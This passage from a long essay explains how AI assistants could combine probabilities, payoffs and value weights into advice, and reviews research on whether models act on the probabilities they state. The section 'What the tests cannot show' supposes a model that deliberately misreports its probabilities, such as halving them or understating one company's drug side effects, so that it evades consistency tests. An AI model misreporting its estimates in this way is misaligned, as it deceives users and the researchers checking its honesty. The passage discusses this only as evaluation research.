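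Researchers could test it with existing methods. They could ask people facing a real decision for their trade-offs, randomly assign them to set their own weights or edit a model's, and then compare their choices with the original trade-offs. Witteman and colleagues recommend that such trials also measure regret and allow enough time for it. In one trial they reviewed, the benefit appeared only a year after patients had acted on their decision.

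## Combining the numbers into a recommendation

Once an assistant has the probabilities, payoffs and weights, it only has to multiply and add. Suppose an engineer with a secure job has an offer from a start-up that has a 30% chance of succeeding. She cares about income, free time and learning, and scores each possible outcome from 0 to 100 (the figures are illustrative):

| | Income | Free time | Learning |
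|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the job | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Leave, and the start-up succeeds | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Leave, and the start-up fails | 20 | 20 | 80 |

She gives income a weight of 50%, free time 30% and learning 20%. The assistant first works out a weighted score for each row:

Stay: 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 58

Start-up succeeds: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 76

Start-up fails: 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32

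It then averages the two start-up scores in proportion to their probabilities:

Leave: 0.3 × 76 + 0.7 × 32 = 45.2

On these numbers, she should stay. The gap is 12.8 points, but she can't tell from that alone how wrong the inputs would have to be for the advice to change.

### Sensitivity analysis

The assistant can answer that with *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing one number at a time. If the chance of success is p, leaving scores 32 + 44p, which equals the 58 for staying when p is 26/44, or 59%. The formula for the decision threshold gives the same result. She loses 26 points if she leaves and the start-up fails, and misses out on 18 if she stays and it would have succeeded, so the threshold is 26 / (26 + 18). She may think 30% is too low, but the recommendation to stay changes only if she puts the chance above 59%.

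The same method works for the other inputs. When one weight changes in this table, the other two keep their proportions to each other.

| Input | Value used | Leaving wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | above 59% |
| Weight on learning | 20% | above 33% |
| Weight on free time | 30% | below 11% |
| Weight on income | 50% | (no value changes the advice) |
| Income score if the start-up fails | 20 | above 57 |
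| Free-time score at the start-up | 20 | above 63 |

Income has the largest of the three weights, but changing that weight would not change the recommendation. The start-up's average income score is only 44, so a higher weight on income favours the job. A lower weight leaves more for free time and learning, which in their present proportions also favour the job. Her income score if the start-up fails matters more. It could rise well above 20 if her employer promised to take her back, and she can ask whether they would.

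Changing one number at a time can make advice look safer than it is. Raising only the chance of success to 45%, or only the weight on learning to 28%, doesn't change the recommendation, but making both changes does, because leaving then scores 55.5 and staying 54.2. An assistant should also try a few plausible combinations, especially ones in which several errors favour the same option.

A colleague of hers has the same offer and agrees with every score in the first table, but weights income at 40%, free time at 10% and learning at 50%. For him, staying scores 42, and leaving scores 92 if the start-up succeeds and 50 if it fails. He should leave whatever the probability of success, since even failure scores higher than staying. The two engineers get opposite advice, and better forecasting would not change that. For him, the assistant can stop researching the start-up's prospects and check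 the score of 80 for learning after a failure, which contributes 40 of the 50 points.

The calculation also shows what more information would be worth. Suppose the first engineer could find out for certain, before resigning, whether the start-up would succeed. She would leave in the 30% of cases where it would succeed and stay in the rest, for an average score of 0.3 × 76 + 0.7 × 58 = 63.4. That is 5.4 points better than staying without finding out. Working for the start-up at weekends for a few months would not make her certain, so such a trial could be worth at most 5.4 points to her. Her colleague would gain nothing from a trial, because he would leave whether or not the start-up was going to succeed.

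*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) lists sensitivity analysis among the classical methods that language models could carry out, and suggests identifying which criteria influenced the result most. The calculations take only a few lines of code, and an assistant that can run code should do them that way, since a model may make mistakes when it writes out the arithmetic in prose.

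### DeLLMa

The best-known early test of whether this procedure gives better advice is a system that Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built around GPT-4 and other models of the time. For a farmer choosing which fruit to plant, it works in four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the farmer's revenue, such as the weather or demand, with a few possible values for each.
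2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings into probabilities.
3. The program draws possible futures from those probabilities and pairs each one with each fruit. The model ranks the pairs in batches, for example apples in a dry year with strong demand against pears in the same year. A statistical formula turns the rankings into payoffs.
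4. Ordinary code averages the payoffs for each fruit and picks the highest.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 120 farming problems and 120 stock problems. There was one farming problem for every combination of two or more fruits from a set of seven. The model received a US government report from September 2021 along with prices and yields, and the correct answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield the following year. The stock problems combined seven stocks in the same way. The model saw 24 monthly prices for each stock and chose one to hold during December 2023.

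The gains were large. The table's figures come from *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports DeLLMa's GPT-4 results from the original paper and adds results from running DeLLMa on the newer GPT-4o.

| Model and method | Farming problems correct | Stock problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4 with DeLLMa | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 50.8% | 26.7% |
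| GPT-4o with DeLLMa | 27.5% | 34.2% |

When asked directly, GPT-4 did slightly worse than picking at random from each menu, which would get about 30% right. With five fruits on the menu, it got none of the 21 problems right, while guessing would get about four. Liu and colleagues found that models' direct answers tended to follow the report's tone and did not account for other possible outcomes. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, did little better, at 33.3% and 35.0%.

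The 120 farming problems provide much less evidence than 120 independent problems would, because they are all choices among the same seven fruits in the same year. The fruit that earned the most is an option in 63 of them. Identifying that fruit is enough to get all 63 right, and identifying the runner-up as well brings the total to 94, or 78%. DeLLMa's 70% could therefore reflect one or two good judgements about fruit. The stock problems have the same weakness, since they all depend on a single month.

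Liu and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities mattered by making every value of every factor equally likely and leaving the other steps unchanged. GPT-4 then scored 58.3%, compared with 60.0% using its own probabilities, a difference of two problems in 120. Gemini 1.5 also lost two problems. Claude 3 lost ten, although its forecasts were the worst calibrated of the three. Liu and colleagues conclude that the forecasting step appears to be beneficial. For GPT-4, though, nearly all of the improvement remained without its own probabilities. That improvement most likely came from having to compare the options in many imagined futures, which an assistant could do without stating any probabilities.

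The payoffs have been tested less. When the researchers compared pairs of outcomes themselves, they agreed with GPT-4's rankings 70.4% of the time and with each other 77.5% of the time. GPT-4's result is respectable, but the goal in every problem was to make money, so nobody had to trade income against anything else.

Rankings also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. *PlanU* (2025) describes a choice between a stock that always returns 0.9 and one that has a 60% chance of returning 1 and otherwise returns nothing. The first is better on average, 0.9 to 0.6, but DeLLMa and several other methods did poorly on this problem. The ranking step may explain DeLLMa's failure. A program that has only the order of the three returns might space their values evenly, at 100 for 1, 50 for 0.9 and 0 for nothing. The risky stock would then score 60 and the safe one 50.

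In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o did far worse with DeLLMa than GPT-4 had, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. On the farming problems, it did worse with DeLLMa than when asked directly. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and their paper gives two different farming scores for GPT-4o's step-by-step answers, 56.7% in one place and 31.7% in another. Their result is still a reason not to treat DeLLMa's original gains as established. No one appears to have published a rerun on a 2026 frontier model.

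The DecisionFlow system leaves out the probabilities of different futures. The model lists the attributes of each option, scores how relevant each attribute is to the goal, discards the less relevant ones and adds up what remains. With GPT-4o, it answered 76.7% of the farming problems and 64.7% of the stock problems correctly. But the farming score depended heavily on how many factors the model kept for each fruit, which a sensitivity analysis of the method would have shown. Keeping the three most important factors gave 76.7%, while keeping two gave 52.5% and keeping all of them gave 59.2%.

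Human reviewers found that DecisionFlow was least accurate when scoring and discarding attributes. The model also made mistakes in the final recommendation. In one emergency-room case, it calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 for two strategies, then recommended the one with 1.17.

Structure seems to help most when there are many options. DeLLMa's advantage over direct answers was largest on farming decisions with more options. Han and colleagues, who studied legal questions, also found that explicit structure helped more when there were several options than on yes-or-no questions. They also report that reliability fell as the procedure got longer and needed more coordination.

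### Numbers that a user can edit

If an adviser's numbers are open to inspection, a user who knows better can correct them. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, built a system for this. To judge a loan application, for example, a language model first proposes yes-or-no factors, such as whether the applicant has a good credit history. The system then invents up to 256 applicants with different combinations of these factors and asks the model how likely approval is for each one. The model answers in seven phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", because He and colleagues found it more consistent with phrases than with figures. A statistical procedure estimates what number each phrase stands for and, at the same time, fits this formula:

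ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + terms for pairs of factors

Each f is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and each b is how strongly that factor counts. When a new application has no information about a factor, the model fills in plausible values 50 times, and the system averages the results.

A user who thinks credit history should play no part can set its b to zero and delete its pair terms. In He and colleagues' example, this raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. The b values and pair terms describe how much facts change a prediction, so they are not value weights like those in the engineer's choice. But changing them can still reflect a value judgment, since a loan officer might remove credit history because it predicts badly or because she considers it unfair.

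On five sets of questions about stocks, credit and everyday reasoning, the open model Qwen-3-32B averaged 78.6% correct with IDEA, and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.9% when reasoning step by step. That difference is too small to mean much. Comparing Qwen-3-32B with and without IDEA is more informative. The model averaged 73.2% when asked directly for a probability, so IDEA added about five points. IDEA added only 0.2 points for the smallest Qwen model.

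The case for editing the numbers is stronger. When He and colleagues told ordinary models in plain language to ignore a factor, the instruction removed only 6% to 43% of its influence. When they asked for one factor to count, for example, three times as much as another, the models missed the requested ratio by 63% to 95% on average. IDEA follows both kinds of instruction exactly, because it solves for the numbers that satisfy them. In a user study, experts who edited the numbers corrected 38% of IDEA's errors, while equivalent feedback in words corrected 12% of the errors made by a model reasoning step by step.

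The guarantee covers only the formula. A language model still reads the application, and it can see the credit history while filling in missing facts. If a bad credit history leads the model to infer that the applicant's job is unstable, credit history still affects the result even after it is deleted from the formula. An assistant that lets people edit its numbers should also show them which facts it read from their case and which it guessed.

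### Whether a model acts on its own numbers

Editing a probability is pointless if the model ignores probabilities when it makes its recommendation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate this problem from poor forecasting. They measure regret, the extra expected loss from a model's choice compared with the best choice given the true probability, and split it in two:

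total regret = loss from a wrong probability + loss from not acting on the stated probability

The patient in the decision-threshold example should be treated if the risk of illness is above 10%. At a true risk of 15%, waiting causes a regret of 0.5, the difference between expected harms of 1.35 and 0.85. If the model gives a risk of 8% and recommends waiting, the wrong probability accounts for all of that regret. If it gives 15% and recommends waiting, the error is in the decision. If it gives 8% and recommends treatment, it has made both errors, but they cancel out, so the patient gets the right advice even though the explanation is wrong.

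Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases and asked for a probability and, in a separate conversation, a decision. Leading models with reasoning switched on made no errors on simple tables. When each case had three features, GPT-5.5 with reasoning had a regret of 0.005, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, all of it from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, its regret was 0.029, about three quarters of it from not acting on the probability it had stated. Even when given the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the better action only 87% to 90% of the time.

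For the smaller model Qwen3-8B, they also compared asking for the decision separately with asking for it right after the probability, in the same conversation. Asking in the same conversation led to better decisions, but it did not improve the probability estimate itself.

An assistant can also learn to give better advice without its stated probabilities improving much. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on its decisions about hail warnings, its regret fell by 0.184, but the part due to wrong probabilities fell by just 0.020. Developers who judge an assistant only by its recommendations could therefore end up with one that gives good advice but unreliable probabilities.

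Small models have more basic problems. In October 2026 Yamin and colleagues tested six open models small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware. They wrote 200 cases from 20 fields, including medicine, finance and education, combined each with five pairs of error costs, and described the costs in eight ways, for example as an insurance decision or a bet. For any stated probability and pair of costs, exactly one action was correct.

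When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. Larger models did only slightly better. Writing out the calculation first cut the error rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the smaller models still got 15% to 50% of decisions wrong, even with a worked example.

The models also changed their probabilities when they were told what was at stake. The evidence about the student or patient was identical, yet the stated chance moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation when the models answered directly, and writing out the calculation didn't reliably prevent this. This weakens one of the main arguments for explicit recommendations, that separating the chance of an outcome from its badness keeps dread out of the estimate. It is safer to ask for the probability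 in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the stakes, and then use that number in the calculation.

In half of the cases, Yamin and colleagues then replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. As in the student example, the model should make no recommendation when a cost is missing. When the models answered directly, they correctly identified the costs that were present only 11% to 43% of the time. Reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87%.

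Training fixed much of this. The researchers trained each model on its own probabilities, paired with the action those probabilities implied, without telling it what had happened. The models then applied the rule well in fields they hadn't trained on, but less well when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. After training on short answers, five of the six models identified missing costs at least 93% of the time. Asking one model to both check for missing costs and decide made the decisions worse, so the researchers had one trained model check and another decide. This got 88% to 99% of cases fully right for five of the six models. An assistant can do something similar by first listing the probabilities and payoffs it has, then calculating only if none is missing.

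### Gains and losses

A 30% chance that the start-up succeeds is the same as a 70% chance that it fails, and the calculation treats them identically, but language models often don't. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and set the probability of a good outcome at four different levels in each. They described each probability as a chance of success or as a chance of failure, and asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

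The advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Changes between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. In the most common change, the advice was "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success and "no" when it mentioned failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice most often, in 63.3% of cases, but GPT-5 also did so in 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8%.

In a follow-up with three models and 32 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts to sound like ordinary conversation. The advice still changed in 34.2% of cases. Repeating the same prompt changed it in only 7.1%, so random variation can't explain the effect. When the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate fell to 6.7%. Telling the models to work out the missing probability and ignore the wording reduced it only to 22.8%.

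Stating both probabilities takes little effort, and an assistant can do it before it reasons about a question. But the remedy works by making the two prompts nearly the same, so it doesn't show that the models have become better at handling either wording alone. Zhang and colleagues also warn that consistent advice may still be wrong. A model that said "no" every time would have gotten a perfect score on their test. Most of their scenarios didn't say how good or bad the outcomes would be for the person, so there was no threshold and often no correct answer.

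Giving models the payoffs may help. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models equivalent instructions in three forms: a probability threshold, the penalty for each of the two errors, and the odds of a bet. The form affected the most capable models much less than weaker ones.

### When people break a judgement into parts

Experiments on people support both sides. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong asked people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. Working in parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. One reason is that errors can multiply. Someone who overestimates three factors by 20% each ends up 73% too high, so she should guess the total directly if she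 can get within 20% that way. For the same reason, an assistant with good records of how many cafés survive shouldn't replace them with a long chain of guesses about rent, footfall and prices.

The evidence is more favourable when people already have the parts and only need to combine them. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) reviewed studies in which experts and formulas used the same information about applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance, while the experts' overall judgements correlated 0.28. This agrees with Dawes's results on equal weights and gives an assistant a good reason to do the final sum by formula, at least where there is a later outcome to predict.

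Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found the opposite for matters of taste. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The average correlation between students' ratings and trained experts' rankings was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams, and 0.11 for those who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. In a second experiment, students chose psychology courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which is close to filling in the engineer's table. Both groups chose less in line with expert opinion than students who did neither.

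Wilson and Schooler suggest two explanations. People who list reasons think of ones that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then give them too much weight. People who rate many attributes find something good and something bad about every option, so the options start to look alike. An assistant that asks about ten aspects of each job could have either effect.

Experts don't decide which jam a student ought to like, so a student who comes to prefer a different jam after thinking about it may not have made a mistake. That objection doesn't apply to a later study by Halberstadt and Levine, *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games* (1999), because games have winners. Basketball fans who analysed their reasons before predicting the results picked fewer winners than fans who didn't.

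In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like a set of advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of a river. A stronger claim, that people choose best among complicated options after being distracted from thinking about them, has done poorly in tests. Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested it on 399 people in *On Making the Right Choice* (2015) and found no benefit from distraction.

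So an assistant can safely analyse the start-up's finances in detail, but it should be more careful about making the engineer justify how much she would enjoy working there. She might do better to spend a day at the office and then give one overall score for how much she expects to enjoy it.

Her overall impression can also be useful after the calculation. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, and only then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. That intuitive rating predicted the recruits' performance as well as the sum of the six scores did. The assistant could show the engineer that staying scores higher, 58 to 45.2, and ask how she feels about it. If she is disappointed, the table may be missing something she cares about, such as the chance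 to work with an old friend.

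## Testing whether the stated probabilities guide the advice

The engineer with the start-up offer can check every multiplication in her table, but she can't tell from it whether the 30% chance of success influenced the advice. The assistant may have favoured the secure job from the start, perhaps because most written career advice is cautious, and then produced a probability to match.

A model's stated probabilities can be well calibrated without guiding its advice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the estimate is perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model recommends treating 50 of these patients and not treating the other 50. Of the 50 it recommends treating, 24 have heart disease (48%), compared with 6 of the other 50 (12%). Something in the records distinguished the two groups, and it affected the model's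 recommendations but not its stated probability. A patient who reads "30%, so treat" is given a poor explanation of the recommendation, even though 30% is the correct average for all 100 patients.

Training can also make a model's stated probabilities more accurate without improving its decisions much. Sun and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B only to state accurate probabilities of severe hail. The loss from wrong probabilities fell by 0.125, but total regret fell by only about 0.02 when the researchers asked for the hail warning in a separate conversation. Total regret fell by 0.111 when they asked in the same conversation, which still contained the stated probability.

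### The sufficiency and monotonicity tests

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues propose two tests of whether a stated probability explains a model's choices. Both need only the model's answers, so outsiders can run them on commercial systems. A researcher collects many cases with known outcomes, then asks the model for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer can influence the other.

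The sufficiency test asks whether the choice says anything about the outcome that the stated probability has left out. If p is the stated probability, a is the choice, and θ is 1 when the patient is ill, a model passes when, for every p and a,

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

In the example, the right-hand side is 30%, but the left-hand side is 48% for patients the model would treat and 12% for the rest, so the model fails the test.

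A model could pass this test by picking both its probabilities and its choices at random, since neither would then depend on the patient. The monotonicity test therefore checks whether the choices shift steadily as the probability rises. In the simple case of two options, a model fails if it treats 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, 60% of those at 30%, and 40% of those at 50%, because the share it treats falls as the risk rises from 30% to 50%.

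With more than two options, let q_a(p) be how often the model chooses action a when it states p, and let d_a be how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. For any two probabilities p < p′, the test requires

Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

The researcher doesn't know the values of d, so a program searches for values that satisfy the inequality. The model fails only if none exist.

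Neither test assumes particular payoffs or perfect choices. The only important restriction is that payoffs depend only on the action and the outcome. Without this restriction, any behaviour would pass. For example, a model that treated only patients called Smith could be said to place a special value on treating Smiths. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if it behaves like some roughly rational agent who sincerely holds the stated probabilities.

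### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four diagnosis tasks. Two used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a pediatrician had built for fever and crying. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. The AI models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Two of the four AI models were GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning.

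The stated probabilities failed the sufficiency test in all 16 pairings of model and task. To measure by how much, the researchers predicted each outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the choice together, and compared the squared errors.

| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the choice | Tasks with a strictly steady shift in choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
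| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For the 100 patients in the example, knowing the choice would reduce the squared error from 0.21 to 0.178, or by 15%, about the same as for Llama. Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. But among patients with a stated risk of 30%, a 5% reduction would result if those the model would treat had a 40% risk and the others 20%. Many patients would want to know which group they were in.

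However, adding the choice clearly improved the predictions in only 8 of the 16 pairings. The gaps were largest for heart disease, where the average reduction was 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the gaps, because a correction that turns 30% into 35% does so for every patient at 30% and can't separate those the model would treat from the rest.

The models did better on monotonicity. Choices shifted strictly with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 pairings, and the results in 6 others were consistent with choices that stayed level over part of the range. Only Llama's choices on the fever task clearly shifted in the wrong direction.

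Some of the sufficiency failures may come from using separate conversations for the estimate and the choice. If a model's estimate varies from one run to the next, its choice reflects a second estimate, and two estimates contain more information than one. The choice would then help predict the outcome even if the model always followed its own estimate.

### Predicting a model's other answers from one number

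If a model acts on the probability it states, that probability should predict its decisions. Smolin and Wilder tested this by asking nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response. Three questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, a phrase or a range. The other 13 asked for decisions, and most of these included a threshold, penalties for the two possible errors, or the odds of a bet.

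Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision, they fitted

ln(P(act) / (1 − P(act))) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

A large β means the model switches sharply from not acting to acting, and α and β together give the value of z at which it switches. The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

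They then predicted the other 15 answers from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this kept over 90% of the above-chance performance achieved with the full set of answers. For example, if predictions from the full set ordered 90% of pairs correctly, predictions from the stated probability would order at least 86% correctly. This is encouraging for explicit recommendations, because a user normally sees only one number.

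A model can do well on this measure and still misuse its probabilities. One that always acted as if a stated 20% were 40% would rank every case correctly but recommend treatment to people who should decline it. The probability at which a model's advice switches therefore matters too. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to switching at the threshold in its instructions, whichever wording the researchers used. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. Their stated probabilities were still informative, but a user couldn't rely on "your risk is 20% and your threshold is 10%" to explain the advice.

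The stated probability also depends on how the model happened to reason. For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning.

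If a user gets a recommendation in one conversation and asks for the probability in another, the probability may therefore come from different reasoning than the recommendation did. Averaging several runs, as in the café example, makes the estimate more stable, but the assistant then has to calculate its recommendation from the average. If it takes the recommendation from one run and the probability from all five, the two may be inconsistent.

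### Bets, searches and withheld answers

Earlier experiments found much weaker agreement between models' stated probabilities and their choices. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for the probability of events in 366 Metaculus questions, then gave them an imaginary $100 to bet at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 30% chance should bet on "No" if the market's odds imply 45%. Each model bet on the side implied by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most of the models had no trouble with the same task for a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic.

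The models were given the market's odds only when they placed the bet, and were instructed to form an estimate at that point. Seeing odds of 45% could reasonably raise an estimate of 30%, but any estimate below 45% still calls for a bet on "No", so this explains small bets better than reversed ones. Random variation between runs could reverse a bet when the estimate was close to the odds, but it shouldn't reverse most bets. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since the only worked example in the sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print is a bet on "Yes".

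Their other two experiments usually found a positive link between confidence and behavior, but a weaker one than one would hope for. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a reliable search tool. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but some models showed almost no relationship. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. On a scale where 1 means a model holds on to its answers more often the more confident it is, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. This experiment used either the model's internal probability or the share of repeated answers that agreed, instead of stated confidence.

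Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance. Neither figure is precise, because there were only seven models.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that models' stated confidence predicted their behaviour better than it predicted whether their answers were correct. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran measured how often an answer the model gave had received higher confidence than one it withheld, and how often a correct answer had received higher confidence than an incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 for both. The first score was higher than the second by 0.16 on average.

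That gap could arise even if a model's stated confidence is an honest but imperfect estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, for example, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly. To check whether this explained the gap, Kumaran took four models that did not reason at length and removed the part of their stated confidence that their internal answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model would withhold an answer (median score 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). So part of the stated confidence tracked the decision and had no detectable connection with correctness.

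Internal activity in one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, provided supporting evidence. Just after the model answered, and before it received the question about withholding, its activity predicted with a score of 0.94 whether it would withhold the answer. The same activity predicted correctness with a score of only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activity in the direction associated with low stated confidence, the model withheld more answers.

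Stated confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers better than chance, so Kumaran doesn't conclude that it is useless. But "I'm 90% confident" may be a better guide to whether the assistant will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. The experiment tested confidence in answers, and nobody has shown the same effect for probabilities of events such as heart attacks.

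### Why the results differ

The age and size of the models explain much of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and three small open models, while Smolin and Wilder got their best results from much newer systems. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models showed some of the inconsistency that Pal and colleagues had found.

Reasoning before answering also affects how consistent a model's decisions are. Sun and colleagues asked models for decisions at nine different thresholds and looked for the point where each switched from acting to not acting. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 had a single switching point in every case. Without reasoning, it had one in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had one in as few as 44.5% of cases, and no single probability could explain its decisions in the remaining cases.

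A user can try a small version of this test. Suppose an assistant tells the 58-year-old man that his risk of a heart attack is 15%. In four new conversations, he can say that a serious bleed is as bad as a heart attack, twice as bad, four times as bad and six times as bad. He should then take the drug only if his heart attack risk is above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. If the assistant recommends the drug in the first two conversations and not in the last two, its advice fits the 15%. If it still recommends the drug when the threshold is 20%, its advice implies a higher risk than the 15% it stated.

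The tasks differed in how much they told the models about the payoffs. Sun and colleagues stated the loss from each error, as did Smolin and Wilder in many of their questions. Yamin and colleagues let the models decide how bad a missed diagnosis was, and GPT-5 did only slightly better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. More reasoning may help a model apply the losses it is given without making its own judgments of them more consistent. The gap between a model's estimates and its choices may also persist on harder tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in strategic games, models failed to turn their estimates into good moves even after putting those estimates into words.

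The studies also measured different things, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a model gives one event a 30% chance and another a 60% chance, and the market puts both at 45%. If the model is reluctant to bet on "Yes" and bets on "No" both times, half of its bets contradict its probabilities. But if the same reluctance makes it accept only bets on events it considers more than 70% likely, its probabilities still predict its choices perfectly. Pal and colleagues would count the reluctance as inconsistency, while Smolin and Wilder would count it as a shifted threshold.

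Differences in models and methods probably can't explain everything. Even the strongest models in Yamin and colleagues' study failed the sufficiency test, and Kumaran found the same gap whether or not models reason at length. Pal and colleagues suggest that researchers may be asking for confidence in faulty ways, or that models may have no fixed confidence to report, and they think both are probably true. It would help to repeat their betting experiment with current models and show them the market's odds both before they state a probability and before they bet.

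### What the tests cannot show

Passing both tests doesn't show that the probability came before the choice. A model that already favours the heart drug might raise its estimate of the risk to match, and its choices would still shift steadily with its stated probabilities. This is a realistic worry, because the small models in Yamin's later experiments changed their probabilities when they were told what was at stake.

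In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on a choice. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze, interrupted its reasoning at many points, and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier. A probability stated near the end of an answer could likewise come after the model has made its choice.

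The written reasoning still had an effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. They tested only one small model in one maze, but the method could be adapted to advice. A researcher could change the stated risk from 15% to 4% in the middle of an answer and let the assistant continue. For a man whose threshold is 5%, the recommendation should change if the stated risk is guiding it.

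The tests also can't rule out deliberate misreporting. Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk accurately and recommends treatment above 10%, but always states half of its estimate. It tells a patient with a 12% risk that the risk is 6%, and recommends treatment. The halved numbers contain the same information and rank patients in the same order, so the model passes both tests. A researcher who didn't know the model's value weights would conclude that its threshold was 5%, and that it considered a missed illness 19 times as bad as needless treatment, when the real ratio was 9.

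A researcher can catch this model by specifying how bad each kind of mistake is. If that puts the threshold for treatment at 10%, the model will still recommend treatment when it states a 6% probability of illness. The researcher can also compare its probabilities with known outcomes, which will show twice as many ill patients as the probabilities imply. But these checks cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A model that understated the side effects of one company's drugs, and reported everything else accurately, would pass any test that left those drugs out. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass their tests by deception.

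## Testing whether the stated weights guide the advice

Suppose an assistant recommends the university to the woman with three job offers and tells her it gave salary a weight of 50%, the commute 30% and holiday 20%. She does the arithmetic and gets the same result, with 57 points for the university, 50 for the city firm and 40 for the local firm. But an assistant that gave all the weight to holiday would also have recommended the university, and it could have stated the same three weights. Many sets of weights lead to the same recommendation, so finding out which set an assistant is using takes a series of choices.

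### Estimating revealed weights

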